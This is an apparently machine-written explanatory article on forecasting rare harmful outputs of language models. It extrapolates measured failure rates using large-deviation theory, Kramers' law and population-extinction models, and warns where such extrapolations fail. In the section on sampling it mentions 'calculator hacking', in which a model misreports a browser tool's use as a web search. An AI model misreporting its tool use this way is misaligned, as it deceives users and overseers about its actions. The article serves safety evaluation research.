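# Forecasting rare harmful outputs of AI systems from failure rates that can be measured

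## Why some failure rates cannot be counted

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test each model for harmful outputs before releasing it. Such outputs include instructions for making a poison gas, or a false statement about which tools the model has just used. Testers give the model a set of prompts, grade the answers and count the failures. This works when failures are common, but not when a failure is so rare that it never appears in the test. A failure that rare may still occur every day once hundreds of millions of people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day.

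Safety training makes the mismatch worse. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, note that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails only make them improbable. As safety training improves, a test of fixed size therefore reveals fewer failures. A test of a thousand prompts will usually show none, whether the model fails once in ten thousand answers or once in ten million.

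When a failure is too rare to count, testers can forecast its rate instead. They change something about the system so that the failure becomes common, measure its rate under those conditions, find the mathematical law it follows, and extend that law to real use.

### Two sources of chance

A *failure rate* is the probability that an output shows a specified harmful behaviour, given a stated distribution of prompts and a stated sampling method. The definition needs both because the prompt and the answer each vary at random. To the tester, each prompt is a random draw from everything that users type. To produce an answer, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on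 one occasion and usable instructions for causing harm on the next.

Jones and colleagues isolate the randomness of the answer with the *elicitation probability*: the probability p(x) that one fixed prompt x produces the behaviour when the software samples an answer at random. The failure rate r is the average of p(x) over the prompts that arrive:

r = E[p(x)], with x drawn from the distribution of prompts.

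Very different situations can share the same value of r. If r is one in a million, every prompt might fail once in a million answers, or one prompt in a million might fail every time while the rest never fail. A test that samples one answer to each of n fresh prompts cannot distinguish these cases, because the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ in both. The difference appears when someone asks again. A user who wants the harmful answer needs about a million attempts with any prompt if the risk is spread evenly, but only one attempt after finding a prompt that always fails. In tests on instructions for making dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many prompts could be high even though no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

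A failure rate also means little unless the tester says which prompts it was measured on. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, removed the last answer from each and generated a new one with the model awaiting release. Their failure rate is the share of regenerated answers that an automated grader flags. Researchers outside the company don't have these conversations and must use public ones. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that 95% of predictions made from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, fell within a factor of about eleven of the rates in live use. That margin is respectable for behaviours whose rates span four orders of magnitude, but wide for anyone who needs the actual rate.

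The "way of sampling" includes the environment the model runs in as well as the random choice of tokens. One behaviour Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.4, but the rate in live traffic was 35.2. Most of that error apparently came from differences between the test and live environments, such as how the tools behaved, rather than from a change in the prompts.

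### What counting costs

Suppose a tester samples n independent answers and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−rn) for small r. This chance drops to 5% when rn equals ln 20, or about 3. Any rate above about 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of 95% or more, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the rate. After a thousand answers with no failures, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time, even if the true rate is far lower.

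Measuring a failure rate takes far more answers than putting an upper limit on it. When rare failures occur independently, the standard error of their count is about the square root of the count, so a count of 100 has a standard error of 10, or 10%. Collecting 100 failures at a rate r takes about 100/r answers, which is 100 million for a rate of one in a million. Estimating the rate to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about four times as many.

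The traffic of a large deployed model is far larger than these numbers. By mid-2025 ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, who sent it over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI's Adam Fry put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the 2025 rate of messages per user, that would be about 4.3 billion messages a day. The real total may well be higher, since OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that people send roughly 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

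| True failure rate | Clean answers needed to bound the rate at this level | Answers needed to measure it with a 10% standard error | Expected failures per day at 4.3 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 4.3 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million | 4,300 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 4 |

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once a day on average, a tester would need about 13 billion answers without a failure, as many as the system gives in three days.

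The practical limit on counting rare failures is money. At the prices OpenAI announced in July 2026, 100 million exchanges of 500 tokens in each direction cost about $70,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna and about $700,000 with GPT-5.6 Terra. A rich company can afford that, so it can count a failure rate of one in a million. Counting a rate of one in a billion costs a thousand times as much, and the company has to pay again for every new model.

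Grading the answers also costs money and introduces errors. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, which is expensive. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a grader that wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless answers will raise about ten false alarms for each real failure.

OpenAI's practice does not come close to covering the lower rows of the table. The company analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four deployments, and its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that the approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing even one such failure.

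Statistical smoothing does not make a count of zero informative. To compare ratios, Williams and colleagues replaced the raw fraction K/N, for K failures in N answers, with (K + ½)/(N + 1). With no failures in 100,000 answers, this gives five in a million. The result would be the same if the true rate were one in a billion, so the estimate reflects the sample size and hardly anything about the model.

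### Making the failure common

A *control parameter* is a quantity that a tester can change to make the failure more or less common. In an invented example, a tester blends the safe model that a company wants to release with a version of it without safety training. The control parameter is the share of the unsafe model in the blend. The *target setting* is the value at which people will really use the system, which in this example is zero.

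Suppose the blend fails in 10% of answers when the unsafe share is 0.90, in 1% when it is 0.75, and in 0.1% when it is 0.60. Each 0.15 reduction in the unsafe share divides the failure rate by ten. If the pattern holds for four more steps, to a share of zero, the released model fails once in ten million answers. Measuring the first three rates, each with a standard error of 10% of its value, takes about 111,000 answers in total, while measuring the released model's rate directly to the same precision would take a billion.

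The saving depends entirely on the pattern holding. Suppose an unrelated flaw, which the blend does not affect, makes the model fail once in 100,000 answers. This flaw would raise the lowest of the three measured rates by only 1%, too little to detect with a standard error of 10%. At the target setting, it would cause nearly all the failures, and the true rate would be about a hundred times the forecast. To detect the 1% shift at all, the tester would need at least a hundred times as many answers at the same three settings.

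### What a coin shows about extrapolation

The invented blend was designed to follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Large-deviation theory, a branch of probability, explains when real systems behave in a similarly simple way. Its central pattern is *large-deviation scaling*, in which the logarithm of a small probability is proportional to a large number, such as the size of a system.

A coin is enough to see it. Toss a coin n times, let q be its probability of heads, and let s be the fraction of heads that comes up. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, derive

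P(s) ≈ exp(−n I(s)), where I(s) = s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

For a fair coin and 60% heads, I = 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201. The chance of at least 60% heads therefore falls roughly as exp(−0.0201 n).

The number 0.0201 is the *barrier*, the factor of proportionality in the law. It measures how unlikely the easiest route to the rare event is. "At least 60%" includes 70%, but the barrier for 70% is 0.082, so over 1,000 tosses the probabilities are roughly exp(−20) for 60% and exp(−82) for 70%. Results very close to 60% therefore account for almost all the probability of the event. The same form of law describes how weak noise pushes a system out of a stable state, with the inverse of the noise strength replacing n.

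The law is good, though not exact:

| Tosses | exp(−0.0201 n) | Exact probability of at least 60% heads | Law divided by exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.028 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 |

Between the two rows the exact probability falls by more than eight orders of magnitude, and the law predicts the average slope of its logarithm to within 6%. The law gets the probabilities themselves wrong because it leaves out the *prefactor*, a slowly varying factor that multiplies the exponential. For the coin, the prefactor can be calculated. The chance of exactly 60% heads in n tosses is close to exp(−0.0201 n) divided by √(2πn × 0.24). Each additional head multiplies the probability by about 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so including all the outcomes from 60% upwards multiplies this chance by about 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3. The prefactor is then about 2.44/√n. With it,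 the law gives 0.033 for 100 tosses and 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000, the second within about 2% of the exact value.

Nobody has such a formula for a language model, but the coin example shows how well a forecaster could do without one. If the forecaster knew the barrier from theory and measured the probability at 100 tosses, they would predict 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 1,000 tosses. That is less than three times too high, an excellent result for such a long extrapolation. They would do worse if they had to estimate the slope from the data. The exact probabilities at 50 and 100 tosses are 0.101 and 0.028, so the natural log of the probability appears to fall by 0.0254 per toss instead of 0.0201. The forecast for 1,000 tosses would then be 3.3 × 10⁻¹², about 40 times too low. This happens because the prefactor steepens the curve most at small n, where measurement is easy, and the error is dangerous because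 it understates the risk.

The coin can also stand in for the blend of two models. Suppose it is tossed 1,000 times, with its probability of heads, q, as the control parameter and a fair coin (q = 0.5) as the target setting. The chance of at least 60% heads is about 11% at q = 0.58 and about 0.08% at q = 0.55. A straight line through the logarithms of these two values predicts about two in ten million for the fair coin, but the true value is more than a thousand times lower. The line fails because doubling the distance between q and 0.6 roughly quadruples the barrier instead of doubling it. The forecast overestimates the risk in this example, but two measured points could not have shown that the straight line was the wrong law.

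Everything therefore turns on one question: when do failure rates measured where failure is common predict the rate where it is rare?

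## Where exponential laws for rare events come from

Measurements made where failure is common predict the rate where it is rare if one law holds over the whole range. Around 1970 the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out such a law for systems that sit in a stable state while small random kicks push them about. Their theory explains why large excursions become exponentially rare as the kicks weaken, and it gives a way to calculate the barrier. The standard model is the equation

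dX = b(X) dt + √ε dW.

Here X is the state of the system and b(X) is the drift, the velocity at which the system would move without noise. W is Brownian motion, the sum of many tiny independent random kicks, and ε is the strength of the noise. Over a short time Δt, the noise adds a Gaussian displacement with variance εΔt.

A convenient example is a ball in a landscape with two valleys, where the height is U(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 and the drift points downhill, b(x) = −U′(x) = x − x³. The valley floors are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the hilltop at x = 0 is a quarter of a unit higher. A ball that starts in the left valley would stay there forever without noise, but with noise it eventually crosses into the right valley.

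### The cost of a path

Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives the central formula in a few lines. Suppose the system moves at velocity v during a short time Δt, although the drift alone would give it velocity b. The noise must supply the difference, (v − b)Δt. A Gaussian kick of that size has a probability density proportional to exp(−|v − b|²Δt/(2ε)). Successive kicks are independent, so their probabilities multiply and their exponents add. The probability that the system stays close to a given path x(t) is therefore roughly exp(−S/ε), where

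S = ½ ∫ |dx/dt − b(x)|² dt.

S measures how much a path moves against the drift, and is zero for a path that only follows it. As with the coin, when the noise is weak, the easiest path to the rare event accounts for nearly all of the event's probability, so the barrier V is the value of S for that path.

In the example, a ball that climbs from −1 to the hilltop at a constant speed of 1 has an action (a measure of the total push required) of 0.79. A slower climb needs less push at any moment but keeps the ball on the slope for longer. The best constant speed is about 0.28, which gives an action of 0.526. The path with the lowest action varies its speed and has an action of exactly 0.5.

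Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, shows how to find this minimum without trying every path. When the drift is the downhill slope of a landscape, the cost splits into two parts:

S = ½ ∫ |dx/dt − U′(x)|² dt + 2[U(end) − U(start)].

The first part is never negative and is zero when dx/dt = +U′(x), so the ball's climb is its roll down the hill reversed in time. The barrier is therefore twice the height of the hill, or 2 × ¼ = 0.5.

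Many systems have no such landscape, because their drift has a circulating part that is not the slope of any surface. The action formula, which measures how unlikely each path is, still applies, but the most likely way out is generally no longer the reverse of the way back. Yan describes a two-dimensional system, the Maier–Stein model, in which a parameter β controls the circulation without moving the two stable states or the saddle between them. The straight route over the saddle has the same action for every β. Once β exceeds 3, however, a curved route has lower action and the barrier starts to fall. Someone who measured the barrier only at values of β below 3 would find it constant and have no warning of the change.

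Quick recovery from small disturbances does not imply a high barrier either. Yan compares two stable states in a model of plankton and the animals that graze on it. One recovers from small disturbances about twice as fast as the other, yet the simulated system spends only 36% of its time in the faster one.

### How long an exit takes

The mean exit time grows as exp(V/ε). Berglund's sketch of the proof divides time into windows of fixed length. In each window, the system leaves with a probability p of roughly exp(−V/ε). Otherwise it falls back towards the stable state, and the next window is a fresh attempt. The average number of windows before an exit is therefore 1/p, or about exp(V/ε).

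The same argument gives the distribution of exit times. When attempts are independent and each is unlikely to succeed, the waiting time is exponentially distributed, so the chance of waiting more than s times the mean approaches exp(−s). The starting point within the valley does not affect the result, because the system settles long before it leaves. During a run of length t, much shorter than the mean exit time τ, the chance of an exit is about t/τ. This probability follows large-deviation scaling, with 1/ε as the large parameter.

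For a one-dimensional landscape, Kramers' law also supplies the prefactor. In the convention used here, the mean time to cross from a valley floor at x₀ over a hilltop at z into the next valley is

τ ≈ 2π / √(U″(x₀)|U″(z)|) × exp(2[U(z) − U(x₀)]/ε).

The second derivatives U″ measure how sharply the landscape curves at the two points. Papers scale the noise differently, which matters when borrowing a barrier from the literature. Berglund writes √(2ε) where the equation above has √ε, so the exponent there is the height difference divided by ε, without the factor of 2. Confusing the two conventions doubles or halves the exponent.

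In the example the curvatures are 2 and −1, so τ ≈ 4.44 exp(0.5/ε). Berglund also gives an exact integral for one-dimensional systems, which makes it possible to check the formula:

| Noise strength ε | Kramers' law | Exact mean crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 659 | 730 |
| 0.05 | 97,900 | 102,000 |
| 0.025 | 2.16 billion | 2.20 billion |

Extrapolation works well here. A straight line through only the exact times at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, with their logarithms plotted against 1/ε, gives a forecast of 2.0 billion for ε = 0.025. This is only 9% too low, although the time grows more than twenty-thousandfold between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.025. The forecast is close because the prefactor does not depend on ε and because 1/ε is the right quantity to plot against.

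### Systems made of discrete units

In some systems, randomness comes entirely from being made of a finite number of units, such as molecules or animals, and it weakens as that number grows. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2016) reviews how a method that physicists first developed for quantum mechanics applies to such systems. WKB stands for Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin.

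Their main example is the Verhulst model of a population with limited resources. When the population has n members, births occur at a rate Bn and deaths at a rate n + Bn²/N. Here B is the birth rate per individual, N sets the size of the population, and Bn²/N represents deaths from crowding. Time is in units of the average lifetime of an uncrowded individual. If B is greater than 1, births and deaths balance at n = N(1 − 1/B), which is N/2 for B = 2. The population fluctuates around this size for a very long time, but a long enough run in which deaths happen to outnumber births will wipe it out, and an extinct population cannot recover.

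The method starts from a guess, or ansatz, about the long-lived state before extinction. It assumes that the probability of finding n individuals has the form exp(−N S(q)), where q = n/N. For the Verhulst model the function S follows from a simple balance. In the long-lived state the population grows from n to n + 1 about as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n, so

P(n + 1)/P(n) ≈ birth rate/death rate = B/(1 + Bq).

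Under the ansatz the same ratio is exp(−S′(q)), which gives S′(q) = ln((1 + Bq)/B). Adding up this slope from the stable size down to zero gives the barrier,

V = (B − 1 − ln B)/B.

For B = 2 this is 0.1534. The factor 1/N plays the part that ε played for the ball.

The equations also give the optimal path to extinction, along which births happen at the normal death rate and deaths at the normal birth rate. When a population with B = 2 dies out, its last few members typically reproduce at half the usual rate and die at twice the usual rate. The population shrinks along its normal growth curve in reverse, just as the ball climbs the hill by retracing its path down.

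A more careful calculation supplies the prefactor, and Assaf and Meerson give the mean extinction time as

τ ≈ √(2πB/N)/(B − 1)² × exp[(N/B)(B − 1 − ln B)].

For B = 2 the formula gives these values:

| N | Exponent | Mean extinction time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.7 | 1,080 |
| 100 | 15.3 | 1.6 million |
| 200 | 30.7 | 5.3 × 10¹² |
| 500 | 76.7 | 3.3 × 10³² |
| 1,000 | 153.4 | 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ |

Assaf and Meerson found that the formula agreed very well with simulations at B = 2. Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, give an exact sum, which allows a stricter test. For N = 50, starting from the stable size, the sum gives about 1,320, so the formula is 18% too low. The relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

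If a forecaster estimates the barrier by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the table's values for N = 50 and N = 100, the result is 0.1465 instead of 0.1534. Extending that line to N = 1,000 gives an extinction time about 160 times too short. The fit makes extinction look more likely than it is, whereas the same kind of fit made the rare event in the coin example look too rare, because the prefactor in the extinction rate grows with N instead of shrinking. A forecaster who neglects the prefactor therefore cannot assume that the forecast will overestimate the risk.

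### A plausible shortcut that fails

Births and deaths in a large population are numerous and each has a small effect, so biologists have for a century approximated them with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This is called the *diffusion approximation*. The resulting model is of the kind that Freidlin and Wentzell studied, with a drift equal to births minus deaths and a noise variance proportional to births plus deaths.

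The approximation describes everyday fluctuations around the stable size well, but it gets the barrier to extinction wrong. Yu and Li (2018), in *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction*, compare the two barriers for the Verhulst model. The diffusion approximation gives

V = 2[1/B − 1 − 2 ln((1 + B)/(2B))],

which is 0.1507 for B = 2, compared with the correct 0.1534. The barrier is less than 2% too low, but the exponential multiplies this small difference by N. At N = 100 the error shortens the predicted extinction time by a factor of 1.3. At N = 1,000 the factor is about 15, and at N = 10,000 it is about 500 billion. A larger B makes matters worse: for B = 10 the barriers are 0.591 and 0.670, a discrepancy of 34 orders of magnitude at N = 1,000.

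The reason is that the methods assign different probabilities to a step against the drift. If r is the ratio of births to deaths at some population size, the correct slope of the barrier at that size is ln r, while the diffusion approximation gives 2(r − 1)/(r + 1). The two are nearly equal when r is close to 1. At r = 2 they are 0.693 and 0.667. The diffusion approximation uses a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the births and deaths, but the probability of a long run of bad luck also depends on other features of their distribution.

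The Gaussian shortcut overstates the risk in this model, but in others it can badly understate the risk. Suppose a coin lands heads 1% of the time. For the event that at least 5% of tosses land heads, the formula that Burenev and colleagues derive gives a barrier of 0.041 per toss, while a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.081. Over 1,000 tosses, the Gaussian estimate of the event's probability is too low by about 17 orders of magnitude.

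Grasman and collaborators had apparently confirmed the approximation numerically for the Verhulst model. Doering and colleagues point out that all those tests were near the threshold, B = 1, the only place where the approximation gives the right extinction time. The tests therefore don't show whether it is accurate for populations further from the threshold.

### When one large kick is enough

The laws so far are all exponential because an exit requires a long run of small kicks that happen to push in the same direction. If the noise occasionally includes a very large kick, that kick alone can cause an exit, and the exit time may then follow a power law.

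Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, proved this for a ball in a single valley. They added *heavy-tailed* noise to the usual Gaussian noise. In the added noise, kicks larger than u arrive in each direction at a rate of 1/(αu^α), where α lies between 0 and 2. They were motivated by climate research, in which Peter Ditlevsen had found noise of this type, with α ≈ 1.75, in a Greenland ice core that recorded abrupt warmings during the last ice age.

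The exit time follows from counting the kicks that are large enough. Let δ = √ε be the amplitude of the noise, which multiplies every kick, and let the valley end at a distance a on either side of its floor. Between large kicks the ball rolls back to the bottom, so only a kick with δu > a takes it out. Such kicks arrive at a total rate of 2δ^α/(αa^α), and the mean exit time is the inverse,

τ ≈ αa^α/(2δ^α).

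Only the distance out of the valley matters, because a kick that carries the ball that far gets it out however high or steep the walls are.

In the two-valley example, halving ε from 0.05 to 0.025 lengthened the mean crossing time from about 100,000 to 2.2 billion. With heavy-tailed kicks and α = 1.75, halving ε multiplies the mean exit time by only 1.8.

A small heavy-tailed component, like the unrelated flaw in the blended model, can go unnoticed where measurement is easy. Suppose that kicks from this component cause one crossing per million units of time in the two-valley system at ε = 0.05. They shorten the mean crossing time by about 9%, which a tester could easily miss. At ε = 0.025 they cause a crossing every 1.8 million units of time, while the Gaussian noise alone would take 2.2 billion. A forecast based on the exponential law would underestimate the crossing rate by a factor of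 about 1,200.

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich found that exit times are exponentially distributed under heavy-tailed noise too, so a tester cannot detect heavy tails from the shape of the waiting-time distribution. The tester has to look at how the mean waiting time changes with the noise, or at the sizes of the kicks.

Making the large kicks rarer does not simply restore the Gaussian law. Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2007), in *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps*, worked out what happens in between:

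| Rate of kicks larger than u | What causes the exit | Growth of the mean exit time as the amplitude δ shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| u^−r | One large kick | δ^−r |
| exp(−u^α), with α below 1 | One large kick | exp(1/δ^α) |
| exp(−u^α), with α above 1 | Several large kicks together | exp(c \|ln δ\|^(1−1/α)/δ), where c depends on α |
| No separate kicks, only Gaussian noise | A steady climb over the barrier | exp(V/δ²) |

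Even when α is above 2, so that large kicks are rarer than under a Gaussian distribution, the exponent grows only slightly faster than 1/δ, far short of 1/δ². This is because the kicks in these models shrink but arrive as often as before. If they also become more frequent as they shrink, the exit again requires many small steps and the barrier returns. In the Verhulst model, for example, each birth or death changes q by only 1/N, while the number of births and deaths per unit time grows in proportion to N.

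### What a user of the law must defend

An exponential forecast assumes weak noise, one dominant path, a stable starting state and fixed conditions. The same assumptions apply to any system with such a forecast, including a language model in which some control parameter takes the place of ε or N.

**Weak noise.** The theory gives the exponent only in the limit as noise goes to zero. In the two examples above, the formulas, including their prefactors, were already accurate to within 10% to 20% when the exponent was between 5 and 8. But the prefactor is usually unknown, and Yan warns that some systems approach the limit very slowly.

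As noise approaches zero, the path with the lowest barrier dominates, but at moderate noise most failures can follow a path with a higher barrier if there are many more ways to take it. Suppose a system can fail by a narrow route at a rate exp(−1/ε) and by a wide one at a rate 1,000 exp(−1.2/ε), where ε is the noise level. The wide route dominates as long as ε is above 0.029, so a tester who measures only in that range will find a barrier close to 1.2. At ε = 0.01, nearly all failures take the narrow route, and a forecast based on the wide one is about 500,000 times too low. Yan cites a physical example, simulations of a fluid between moving plates in which the rare transitions did not follow the path with the lowest barrier.

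The argument from repeated attempts assumes that the system returns to the same state after each failed attempt, but some populations have no such state. Yu and Li show that if nothing pulls two interacting species back to their starting balance, ordinary fluctuations add up until one dies out, and the extinction time grows as a power of the population size rather than exponentially.

In a system with several stable states, the mean exit time may describe almost none of the exits. Berglund gives the example of a ball that starts in a shallow valley between a deep one on the left and its target on the right. Nearly every run goes straight to the target, but a rare run that falls into the deep valley takes so long to get out that it largely determines the mean. If 999 runs take 100 units of time and one takes 10 million, the mean is about 10,000. The chance of failure in a short run depends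 on the typical time of 100, and a forecast based on the mean would make that chance look a hundred times too small.

The exponential law requires the barrier and the noise to stay the same from one attempt to the next. If they vary, the worst conditions can dominate the average rate. For example, in a large collection of Verhulst populations with B = 2 and N = 100, reducing N to 50 in 1% of the populations raises the average extinction rate roughly fifteenfold.

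Conditions that change over time have a similar effect. Assaf and Meerson describe a population near its threshold that goes through a period without births. If the period lasts as long as one average lifetime, the exponent for extinction falls by nearly half. Random changes in the environment can alter the form of the law. When the birth or death rate fluctuates strongly and quickly, the mean extinction time grows only as a power of N, and when the fluctuations are slow it hardly depends on N. A larger population then gives little extra protection, because a bad year affects all its members at once.

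## How the exponent changes close to a threshold

A ball in a fixed landscape must cross a fixed barrier to escape, so a forecaster only needs to know how the escape time depends on the noise. A tester who makes a failure common by changing a control parameter, such as the share of the unsafe model in a blend, may also lower the barrier. The forecast then depends on how fast the barrier rises as the parameter returns to its target setting.

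The *threshold* is the value of the control parameter at which the safe state stops being stable and the barrier falls to zero. Near the threshold, the barrier usually grows as a power of the distance d from it, and that power is the *scaling exponent*. With an exponent of 2, doubling the distance quadruples the barrier.

Dykman, Schwartz and Shapiro, in *Scaling in activated escape of underdamped systems*, give two reasons why experimenters work near thresholds. Very different systems follow the same few laws there. The barrier is also low, so escapes happen within a reasonable time even when the noise is weak. For example, the exact sum that Doering and colleagues derived gives a mean extinction time of 36 for a Verhulst population with N = 100 and B = 1.2, so observing 100 extinctions takes about 3,600 units of time, compared with about 160 million at B = 2.

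The shared laws hold only near the threshold, however, and the target setting is usually far from it.

### The two standard laws

In the Verhulst model the threshold is at B = 1, where the stable population size shrinks to zero and meets extinction, an *absorbing* state, or one that the system cannot leave. Let d = B − 1. The barrier is the area under the curve ln(B/(1 + Bq)) between q = 0 and the stable size, q = 1 − 1/B. When d is small, this curve is almost a straight line that falls from a height of about d to zero over a width of about d. The area is that of a triangle, d²/2, and the mean extinction time that Assaf and Meerson give for this case is

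τ ≈ √(2π/N) × exp(Nd²/2)/d².

Assaf and Meerson (2009) showed in *Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* that the same triangle appears in a wide class of models, including those in which several individuals are born at once. The constants vary between models, but the triangle's height and width are both proportional to d, so the scaling exponent is 2.

The other standard law applies when a stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear, which mathematicians call a *saddle-node bifurcation*. Near such a threshold the landscape is a cubic curve, U(x) = xd − x³/3. It has a valley floor at x = −√d and a hilltop at x = √d. As d shrinks, the two approach each other and the slope between them flattens. The distance between them is 2√d and the slope is at most d, so the height of the hill must be proportional to d^(3/2). The exact height is (4/3)d^(3/2). With noise of strength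 ε, Kramers' law then gives

τ ≈ (π/√d) × exp(8d^(3/2)/(3ε)).

Populations can have this kind of threshold too. Assaf and Meerson describe a species that needs pairs to reproduce, so that a population below a critical size dwindles even without bad luck. If the death rate μ is too high, no population size is stable. Let d be the fraction by which μ falls short of that limit, and let δ = √d. The stable size is N(1 + δ), the critical size is N(1 − δ), and near the threshold

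τ ≈ (π/(μδ)) × exp((2/3)Nδ³).

Since δ is the square root of the distance, δ³ is d^(3/2), and the scaling exponent is again 3/2.

### Too close and too far

Each law holds only at intermediate distances from the threshold. Too close to it, the exponent is no longer large and the system has no long-lived state to escape from. The first law therefore requires Nd² to be much greater than 1, and the second requires the same of Nδ³. When Nd² is below 2, the growth of the factor 1/d² outweighs the decrease in the exponential, so the first law wrongly gives longer lifetimes as the population gets closer to collapse.

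Too far from the threshold, the curve can no longer be treated as a triangle. The first correction to the Verhulst barrier is −(5/6)d³. The lifetime depends exponentially on N times the barrier, so the law is accurate only when Nd³ is small. The usable range of d is well above N^(−1/2) and well below N^(−1/3). These limits are 0.001 and 0.01 for a million individuals. For N = 100 they are 0.1 and 0.22, which leaves almost no usable range. Doering and colleagues found that the diffusion approximation also fails beyond N^(−1/3).

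At the threshold itself, the extinction time grows as a power of N instead of exponentially. Doering and colleagues proved that it grows as N^(1/2) at the first kind of threshold. For the Verhulst model, their formula gives about 1.97√N plus a logarithmic term. Below the threshold, the time grows only as the logarithm of N, so doubling the population adds a constant to its expected lifetime. Far above the threshold, doubling the population roughly squares its expected lifetime.

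For the merger of a stable and an unstable state, Hathcock and Sethna (2019), in *Reaction rates and the noisy saddle-node bifurcation*, derived one formula that covers both sides of the threshold:

τ = ε^(−1/3) × 2^(1/3) π² [Ai²(z) + Bi²(z)], where z = (2/ε)^(2/3) d.

Ai and Bi are the Airy functions, and d is negative beyond the threshold. At d = 0 the formula gives τ ≈ 6.27 ε^(−1/3). In a population, the noise variance is proportional to 1/N, so the lifetime at this threshold grows as N^(1/3).

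The powers 1/2 and 1/3 follow from the laws above. The first law stops working when d is about N^(−1/2), where its prefactor is about √(2πN). The second stops working when δ is about N^(−1/3), where its prefactor is proportional to N^(1/3).

The formula also shows how accurate Kramers' law is near the threshold. Kramers' law predicts a time that is 10% too short when its exponent is 3.8 and 18% too short when its exponent is 1.3. At the threshold itself, it predicts an infinite time. Errors of 10% or 18% are small for someone who only wants the lifetime at that setting. They matter more to someone estimating the barrier from changes in the lifetime, because most of the change so close to the threshold comes from the prefactor.

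The distribution of escape times also changes. Hathcock and Sethna found it to be nearly exponential when the exponent is 7.5, and nearly Gaussian well beyond the threshold, where the ball slides down a slope. A slide takes a minimum amount of time, so the chance of escape during a short run is much smaller than t/τ. A tester who converts mean times into failure rates as if escapes were independent random events will overestimate that chance in this regime.

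### An extrapolation that fails

A forecaster who finds that the near-threshold law is fairly accurate close to the threshold can still get a badly wrong lifetime by using it further away. For a Verhulst population with N = 100, the law gives a mean lifetime of 46 at B = 1.2, which is 28% above the exact value of 36. At B = 2, d = 1, so the exponent is 100 × 1²/2 = 50 and the prefactor is √(2π/100) = 0.25. The law therefore predicts a lifetime of 1.3 × 10²¹, while the full formula gives 1.6 million.

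| B | Local scaling exponent | Lifetime from the near-threshold law | Lifetime from the full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 46 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 269,000 | 670 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.6 million |

The forecast time is too long by a factor of 800 trillion. If extinction were the harmful event, the forecaster would call it practically impossible, even though it would happen routinely in a large collection of such populations.

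The second column shows why. The *local scaling exponent* is the percentage by which the barrier grows when the distance from the threshold grows by 1%. For the Verhulst model it equals

(B − 1) ln B / [B(B − 1 − ln B)].

The exponent is 2 at the threshold but only 1.85 at B = 1.1, and it keeps falling as B increases, because the triangle grows more slowly than the near-threshold law predicts. Under that law, the triangle's width and height both grow in proportion to d, so at B = 2 each would be 1 and the area would be 0.5. The actual width is the stable population size, 1 − 1/B, which is 0.5 at B = 2 and can never exceed 1. The actual height is ln B, or 0.69. A triangle with these dimensions has an area of 0.173, and the curve sags below its straight edge, which reduces the area to 0.153.

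Measuring the exponent instead of taking it from theory helps, but not enough. Suppose the forecaster knew the exact barriers at B = 1.1 and B = 1.2, which are 0.00426 and 0.01473. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 1.79. Extended to B = 2, it gives a barrier of 0.262 instead of the true 0.153, and the predicted lifetime is still about 50,000 times too long. Since both barriers are exact, this error comes entirely from the extrapolation. The fitted exponent is an average over the measured range, and the true exponent keeps falling as B increases beyond that range.

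In other systems the error runs the other way. For the species that needs pairs to reproduce, Assaf and Meerson give the barrier at any distance from the threshold:

V = 2[δ − √(1 − δ²) arcsin δ].

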